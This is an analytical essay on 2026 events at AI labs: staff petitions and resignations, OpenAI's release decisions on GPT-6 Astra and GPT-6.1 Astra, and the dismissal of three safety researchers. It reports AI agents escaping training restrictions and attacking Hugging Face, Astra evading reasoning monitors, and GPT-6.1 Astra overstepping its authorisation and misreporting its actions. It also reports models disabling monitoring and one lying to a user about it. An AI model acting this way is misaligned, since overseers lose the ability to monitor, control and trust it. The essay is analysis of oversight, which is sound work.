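The signatories did not name any decision they wanted to stop, delay or change, so the petition barely qualifies as internal resistance. Their employers also agreed with them. Anthropic publicly supported the petition on the day it came out, and OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, so Anthropic employees were not defying him by signing it. OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety also signed.

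But employees have a good reason to ask the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk going first. Anthropic accepted this when it dropped its pause pledge. Employees who also accept it would achieve little by persuading only their own company to stop.

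John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He thought the petition would create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and he wanted developers to start designing mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government got involved. Even if the petition wasn't itself resistance, it could make later resistance easier, because someone who has seen hundreds of colleagues' names on it knows who might support a riskier objection.

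The companies' endorsements committed them to nothing beyond helping with the work. That autumn, Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill was an indication of what sort of brake the company would accept. The federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. The bill would also have overridden most of the main state laws on frontier AI.

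Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving the Trump administration broad discretion, because some officials were very hostile to the company. Still, a brake this hard to apply is an odd proposal from a company that had just endorsed better tools for slowing AI down. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law, though the new version apparently still would not let states halt training. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to object to the bill. Objecting would test resistance much better than signing the petition, because they would be opposing something their employer wanted.

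### The three staff letters compared

The table compares the petition with the two earlier staff letters: the one demanding Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive and the Right to Warn letter. The shares are approximate, and the last is based on Trask's headcount.

| | Letter to OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 700 | 13, including former staff | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 |
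| Current OpenAI staff | More than 700 | 4 | 394 |
| Share of OpenAI's staff | Over 90% | Under 1% | About 4% |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | AI companies | US government |
| Request | Directors resign, Altman returns | Freedom to criticise and report risks | Tools for a possible slowdown |
| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None | None |
| Personal risk | Low, with jobs on offer | High | Low, with employers in support |

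Only the letter signed by the largest share of staff forced a company to reverse a decision, and its signatories had a financial reason to sign. By contrast, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that some of its signatories "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

Support for the three letters was widest where signing was safe and the request suited the signatories' interests. The number of signatures was unrelated to the danger to the public. But the requests differed too much for the comparison to show how the same employees would respond to the same request at higher stakes.

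### Why the count rose after 2024

The number of signatories has risen since the Right to Warn letter partly because OpenAI has more employees. It had roughly 770 in November 2023 and, on Trask's count, 10,473 in July 2026. If the four current employees who signed in 2024 came from a workforce of 770 (it was probably bigger by then), the same proportion in 2026 would give about 54 signatories. There were 394. The number of signatories therefore grew about seven times as fast as the workforce, and something else must explain the difference.

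Employees may have signed the petition because the danger had grown. A signatory at OpenAI who goes by viemccoy wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. But the Hugging Face attack also brought far more publicity, which would have helped the organisers reach people who had been worried for years. The petition concerns automated research and does not mention the attack. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reports that employees were circulating the petition before it was public, so some may have signed before they knew what OpenAI's models had done.

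Signing had also become safer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign the Right to Warn letter by name. When he signed the 2026 petition, the launch-day list included 866 other names. As with the 2023 letter to OpenAI's board, each new name lowered the risk for everyone else. But 267 of the launch-day signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some of them presumably still feared signing openly, although their employers' leaders had signed the same document.

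### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views two days later.

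Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. If he is right, a company could employ many sincere safety researchers, review its models at length and still release one it should have held back. Anthropic's head of alignment reposted him and agreed that people there really did believe AI could kill everyone.

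Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. This counters the common suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are a kind of advertising.

It is unclear whether he left because the stakes had risen. In an interview for a *New York Times* report, republished by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear that companies could not control their models. But he called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped", and he had already signed the petition in July, while he still worked at Anthropic. To outsiders, worry that builds slowly and ends in a sudden resignation looks the same as a reaction to the stakes crossing a threshold.

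Something similar happened among his colleagues. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Within days, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All three had signed the petition six weeks earlier, so their views may hardly have changed, even though they were saying more in public.

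Suppose a hundred employees are equally worried. One will speak alone, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. The first statement can then set off all the others, without any change in the danger or in anyone's opinion of it. If the first person stays quiet, outsiders see no resistance. A sudden outburst of objections is therefore poor evidence that people react only above some level of risk, since they may be reacting to how many colleagues have already spoken.

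Some employees went further and urged their own executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six people who spoke to the newspaper. This was internal resistance in the full sense, much closer than the petition to what the optimists expect. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but he did not accept a pause by OpenAI alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to go public within a year, and they feared that agreeing with each other to slow down might break competition law.

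On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She noted that people at AI companies might be asking whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. An organisation like this could matter more than another petition, because if members agreed in advance what they would do when a company broke a particular promise, nobody would have to be the first to object. The group was days old when the newspaper described it and had not yet won anything.

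### What Coxon can be credited with

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the effort. Altman also said that day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ.

Coxon's resignation may have contributed to this reaction, but may not explain all of it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that people had been giving the same warning for a long time, so the size of the reaction this time needs explaining. Employees were also pressing executives for a pause in the same days that Amodei's essay appeared, and the resignation could plausibly have had influence through that pressure.

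But the executives had been moving toward a slowdown for months. Anthropic said in June that it would be good to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI work. Amodei signed the petition in July, and the day after its release Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. A few days before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to work together to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026). The newspaper's account of that week places the essay after the resignation but does not report that Amodei or anyone close to him gave Coxon as the reason for it.

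The resignation may therefore have changed the essay's timing, its tone, or nothing at all. Evidence of staff influence would be much stronger if an executive attributed a specific commitment to pressure from staff, or if minutes showed that employees changed a decision in a meeting. So far, the evidence best supports the claim that Coxon affected what other employees were willing to say in public.

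### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week the company dismissed the three safety researchers. He had spent three and a half years there and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over", he wrote, according to The Indian Express.

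Robinson wanted frontier developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. According to Mint, he asked that companies use the safety expertise of other fields, and that nobody build significantly more capable systems until new science makes it possible to show that models behave safely when unobserved. The first change mostly requires hiring and patience, but the second could require a very long pause, because Robinson thinks that researchers do not yet know how to solve alignment, however hard they try.

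Robinson said the need for more care was new, because AI systems had become far more capable and dangerous than those of only six months earlier. This supports the optimists' view, since an insider with long experience of routine launches decided that the same level of care was no longer enough. thezvi adds that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction and left over the prospect of serious accidents of a more ordinary kind.

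Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thought companies should learn from people using their products what they could not learn otherwise, but he objected that they release products with known flaws, which speeds up the release without teaching them anything. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if AI was now too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned this because of it.

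The two positions are closer than they sound. Trial and error works when mistakes are as easy to undo as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The disagreement is about whether AI's mistakes will stay that easy to undo, and roon's reply offers no way to find out before a serious one happens.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also pointed to more outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. The company had paused several times, at real cost, but its summer pauses mostly came after its models had behaved in unauthorised ways, which is the sequence Robinson was complaining about. Joshua Achiam, who stayed at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct".

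### Protests over smaller dangers

Employees also leave over matters with little chance of catastrophe. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising. Advertising in a chatbot matters a good deal to the company's revenue and could slightly harm many people, for instance by steering them towards things they don't need, but nobody expects it to kill thousands. One case is not enough to establish how common such resignations are, but it rules out the idea that insiders resign only over the gravest dangers.

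Mrinank Sharma, who led safety work at Anthropic, resigned that same month with a warning that the world was in peril. PC Gamer found the announcement frustratingly vague and reports that he planned to move back to the UK and "become invisible" for a while. The magazine's account does not link his resignation to Anthropic's decision about two weeks later to drop its pledge to pause. His language suggests catastrophic risk, but without a decision that he objected to, his resignation cannot count as resistance to one.

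A protest over military uses of AI had a much clearer target. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models in autonomous "kill chains", in which software helps select and attack targets, because it did not think the models were reliable enough. While OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, hundreds of their employees signed a letter urging limits (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The signatories accused the government of playing the companies off against one another, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

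This letter was closer to internal resistance than Pacing the Frontier, which the employers endorsed without giving anything up. The letter's signatories were trying to influence a contract that their own employers were considering and stood to gain from. They appear to have failed at OpenAI, which went on to accept a contract permitting autonomous kill chains, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. The letter may have won concessions that the newsletter does not mention.

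The harm in the military case was also easy to picture, and people have argued about autonomous weapons for years. To organise, employees needed an identifiable decision and enough colleagues who saw it the same way, not a model with a Critical rating. This is roughly what one would expect from research in other workplaces.

### What a resignation does to later checks

An objector who resigns informs outsiders but can no longer object from inside the company. Which effect is larger depends on what the person did there and how much they say on leaving. Coxon trained models and had no formal part in approving them, so Anthropic's reviews probably lost little when he left, while a very large audience heard his warning. Robinson's departure is a greater loss because he oversaw the safety reports that outsiders rely on, and his successor may be less willing to argue for including an embarrassing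 result. OpenAI's safety division had also recently lost its chief, Johannes Heidecke.

Repeated resignations can also leave fewer people willing to object. Imagine a safety team of ten in which four people would object strongly to a dangerous release. If three of them resign in protest over earlier decisions and the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with its approach, only one strong objector remains when the company faces its worst decision. Resistance would then be weakest when it was most needed, even though the staff had protested sincerely. The effect is weaker if the resignations frighten executives into treating the remaining objector better, or if the replacements are just as worried as the people who left.

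The warnings may also lose force with repetition. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI and denouncing it had become "something of a cliché". Someone who leaves with documents or a precise account of one bad decision can still tell regulators something new, but another general warning mostly repeats earlier ones. By that measure, Sharma's departure was the worst for the public, because Anthropic lost a safety leader and outsiders learned almost nothing about the reasons.

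## Two OpenAI release decisions in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On 28 September it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The decisions came within four weeks of each other, so OpenAI's leaders, staff and written rules were much the same for both, although in between an agent got past its internet restrictions during training and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. The decisions look odd together because OpenAI sold the model it called Critical and held back one whose faults sound like an over-eager assistant's.

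### What the Critical rating required

A model can qualify as Critical for cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra qualified. The model got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

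The Critical rating required OpenAI to halt development until it had set a Critical standard for safeguards. The remaining risk of severe harm then had to be small enough both during development and at release. The Preparedness Framework gives examples of suitable safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI was still planning its revision of the framework. When it announced the Critical rating on 1 September, it linked to its post about the April 2025 version.

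OpenAI may have written a Critical standard that it did not publish. It did not describe the stricter controls it announced on 7 August as the Critical standard, but if it regarded them that way, the halt ended almost immediately. Or OpenAI may have thought that the halt did not apply until it settled on the rating, by which time the safeguards were in place. Either interpretation would explain why work on Astra never stopped completely.

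### What OpenAI did before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra doing so without being asked. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. On prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for signs of an attack, were left to catch the rest. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer them more widely to people defending computer systems.

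To see whether Astra would overstep its instructions, OpenAI reused the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

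OpenAI also monitored all outside use of Astra with tools, and could stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. It warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. So the safeguards delayed the product by several weeks and made it somewhat worse.

Those monitors read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had decreased, meaning that its written reasoning let people see less of what it was doing and why. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to sabotage a task, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had mostly evaded them when instructed to, and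 that it had found no hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, the company was releasing its model most capable of hacking with a weaker means of catching bad behaviour, and so depended more on the evidence that Astra behaved well.

Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision. Neither OpenAI's announcement of 1 September nor its safety overview names the person who approved this release or gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient.

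### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held back the next version because it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope and authorisation of its task or in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In testing, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

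The model was better in other ways. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that it wrote better and could handle longer tasks without help. Jain told the newspaper that it was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got hard. He described a trade-off between persistence and safety. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful to customers, but it may also keep going when it lacks permission. The trait that made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe to sell may therefore also have accounted for some of its commercial appeal.

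OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it respected security restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. With both faults, the successor did worse, so OpenAI could hardly make the same argument for it. Misreporting also matters more if the model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, because people then have fewer ways to find out what it did.

Much about the decision is not public. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the *Journal* did not say which. The scores, the pass mark and the date when OpenAI set it are unknown. It is also not publicly known who recommended withholding the model, who made the decision, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing it. InfoCity attributes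 the concerns to researchers who were testing the model, which suggests that the objection began with safety staff. It is equally possible that the model failed a test that automatically blocks a release, in which case nobody had to object.

Outsiders know less about this model than about GPT-6 Astra, partly because under the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments but not for models it decides against deploying. The decision that looks more cautious is therefore much harder to check.

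### What each decision cost

GPT-6 Astra was a very important product. OpenAI said the model probably marked the arrival of AGI, the goal the company was founded to pursue (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Withholding it would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol while rivals kept improving their own models.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI much less. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days and remained available. The day after the announcement, OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its annual developer conference. According to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils GPT 6.1-Sol*, Sol cost $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra on many benchmarks,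 though Astra remained more capable. OpenAI also kept the withheld model's base, intending to give it more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on it, so the money spent on the base was not wasted.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers had been due a new Astra in October, so they waited 17 to 47 days longer. If the withheld model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 2%, which is only a guess, the delay would have cost about $65 million to $180 million in sales, based on the $70 billion run rate that unnamed sources gave Axios. That is a small amount for a company that was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, but the estimate leaves out any customers who went to Anthropic in the meantime.

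### Three explanations for the withheld release

Optimists would say that OpenAI applied stricter checks because more was at stake, which fits the facts fairly well. A model that can break into well-defended systems is far more dangerous when it exceeds its instructions than one that can only draft emails, so it makes sense to demand better behaviour from it. OpenAI had also raised its alignment requirements over the summer. But OpenAI may simply have required a new version to behave no worse than the one it replaces, and that rule would block a harmless model as readily as a dangerous one.

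A cynic would reply that OpenAI gave up little by being careful with GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had an excellent model on sale and another launching the next day, and that it could show its promises meant something. OpenAI did sell GPT-6 Astra, which had no comparable substitute, despite its Critical rating and reduced monitorability. The company therefore looks strict only when it has little to lose. The comparison is unfair in one respect, though, because by OpenAI's account GPT-6 Astra had passed the kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

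Public incidents may also have made the company cautious. Since July its agents had repeatedly gone where they were not allowed, and it disclosed another set of cases three days before it announced that it was withholding the model. If OpenAI had released a model that same autumn knowing that it exceeded its authority, the release would have been very hard to defend after another attack. OpenAI had stressed in August that its new measures were more than a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The incidents could have taught OpenAI that overstepping causes real damage, or only made it afraid of more bad publicity, and either would have led to the same decision.

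All three explanations predict what happened in September, and more than one may be true. Their predictions differ for cases where the model has the same two faults but one circumstance changes.

| Changed circumstance | If safety stakes drove the decision | If low cost drove it | If recent incidents drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute on sale | Withheld | Released | Withheld |
| A year without incidents | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
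| A much less capable model | Released | Withheld | Withheld |

None of these cases has occurred in public, but OpenAI's records could settle part of the question. If OpenAI set the pass mark before July and made it stricter for more capable models, safety stakes would be the most likely explanation. If it set the mark in September, after seeing the results, the incidents or the low cost would look more important. Older models' scores on the same two tests would also help, since OpenAI may have released models that scored just as badly.

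OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its higher risk rating. The model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the first OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If its developers had corrected both faults before release, the September check worked as intended, but if the faults remained, the September decision would look more like brief caution. Bloomberg's account of the launch repeats the old complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra but does not report how the new model compares.

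### A higher bar for release than for internal use

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). A model can therefore be too unsafe to release but still acceptable for further training or internal use. OpenAI kept training from GPT-6.1 Astra's base, though it is unclear whether employees kept using the withheld model itself.

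Some difference is justified, because developers use training to make a model behave well and so can't demand good behaviour before they start. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. A badly behaved model in a secure environment may well be safer than a better-behaved one that millions of people can use.

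But OpenAI's isolation failed in the summer's break-ins, before any customer had the models. The framework addresses this danger at the Critical level, where it requires the risk to be small enough during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Jain's statement is compatible with that requirement if isolation makes up for weaker alignment. The lower bar inside the company would conflict with the requirement if it means that OpenAI accepts more risk overall, and the conflict would concern the models where the framework matters most.

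Stopping development would also be a much larger sacrifice than withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. After that model failed, OpenAI could plan more training, study what had gone wrong and release a successor seven weeks later. A pause triggered before release would stop some or all of the training a company normally uses to fix a model. The developer would have to find another remedy, such as better isolation, or wait without knowing when it could sell anything new. OpenAI's willingness to delay one version is weak evidence that it would accept such a pause.

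RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove their safeguards are good enough before crossing each new capability threshold, including by showing that people can monitor the systems well enough. The main check would then happen during development. Because the requirement would also apply to rivals, each company would lose less by delaying. A decline like Astra's could also become a reason to stop, depending on where developers set the minimum.

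OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed close to a planned launch. A model that fails the first review has no launch to cancel, so outsiders may never learn that it existed or whether anyone wanted to approve it.

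## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, three days after saying it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and that the company's reasons were a pretext. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, although OpenAI's own records could settle parts of the dispute.

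### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper about chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. They argued that developers should preserve this reasoning because it helps people see how AI agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

At OpenAI, Korbak studied why the reasoning of Astra and similar models had become harder to monitor. He was also the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment tests and took part in the same investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she joined OpenAI to help run its work on safety cases.

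None of the three researchers is known to have had the power to stop a release. They could advise, and they criticised the company in public. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The leak inquiry

The dispute began with a question about how to design models. A reasoning model usually works through a long problem by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. A more opaque design would let it carry more of that work forward as internal numbers that people can't read. This might make the model more capable, but it would leave monitors with less to check.

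In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for AI developers to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

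Korbak, by contrast, was in touch with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access. He messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

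On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

Investigators questioned the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

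### The two accounts

When the news broke, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October its research leaders published a longer statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond the matters the researchers had discussed. They added that OpenAI is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

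The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Each reports hearing a different reason, in posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and in statements to the *Journal*. Their answers come mostly from the letter that Korbak and colleagues published on 8 October.

| Researcher | Reason reported | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
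|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, consulted his managers and worked with the knowledge of board members and executives | As for Korbak |
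| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

All three deny being the source of the article about Astra. They say they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their work towards an agreement between companies to limit such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

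Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes Balesni's view that the three researchers were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He later sounded less certain, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people.

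### What is missing from both accounts

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke or what the further breach was. It may be unable to explain the breach without revealing confidential information, and employers rarely discuss dismissals publicly. But a company with a weak case would also benefit from staying silent. The researchers have not published their remaining messages to Greenblatt or the authorisation Balesni describes.

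The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they sound, because their value depends on how many innocent people also use them. In a made-up example, if one in ten of the people under suspicion had leaked something, and 80% of the leakers and 50% of the rest used disappearing messages, finding the setting on someone's phone would raise the chance that they had leaked from 10% to about 15%. If just 5% of the rest used it, the chance would rise to 64%. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which, if true, puts the case closer to the first example. Using Signal for company business could still have broken a rule, whatever the messages said.

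Wang's case should be easier to resolve. She says that she opened one sensitive email by accident and that OpenAI accused her of repeated access. The company's access logs might show which account is right, but the two inboxes were combined, and the logs may not show whether a click was deliberate.

Wiblin finds it suspicious that OpenAI gave three people different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings. The suspicion is reasonable, but investigators who search several people's phones for leaks may well find a different breach on each. An employer might also dismiss everyone at once to prevent them from warning each other. OpenAI does tolerate some dissent, since 394 employees signed the petition Wang had helped inspire and there is no sign that it dismissed the rest.

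Both accounts could also be partly true. If many employees use Signal to talk to outsiders, they may all be breaking a rule, and managers could choose to enforce it only against those whose advocacy is inconvenient. OpenAI's treatment of employees who used Signal for something harmless, such as recruiting, would help show whether this happened.

### Questions from Congress

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reports that campaigners called the three researchers whistleblowers on the day the news broke, before either side had given a detailed account. Four weeks later, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". The term fits the researchers' internal warnings, since Balesni reported a danger to people who could act on it. It fits their outside contacts less well, because they say they disclosed nothing confidential.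 Calling them whistleblowers also does not settle whether the law would protect them.

The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They also asked OpenAI to keep its training pause in place until there was independent oversight, but it had already resumed training. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied or whether the researchers have taken legal action.

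They also described an earlier warning that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

If this account is accurate, some staff recognised the danger of these tests in advance and objected while there was still time to change something, but executives overruled them, giving the release schedule as their reason. That stated reason would make the episode much more direct evidence than the dismissals that commercial pressure overrode internal resistance. However, the account is third-hand, and Constantin does not report OpenAI's response to it.

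### The researchers' recommendations and the outside assessors

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders.

The first recommendation was that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

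The researchers also asked OpenAI and other developers to hold off on changes that make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI. This is weaker than what the researchers asked for, because it would let the company wait for its rivals to agree. After the dismissals, according to The Hans India, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during tasks. In one case, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

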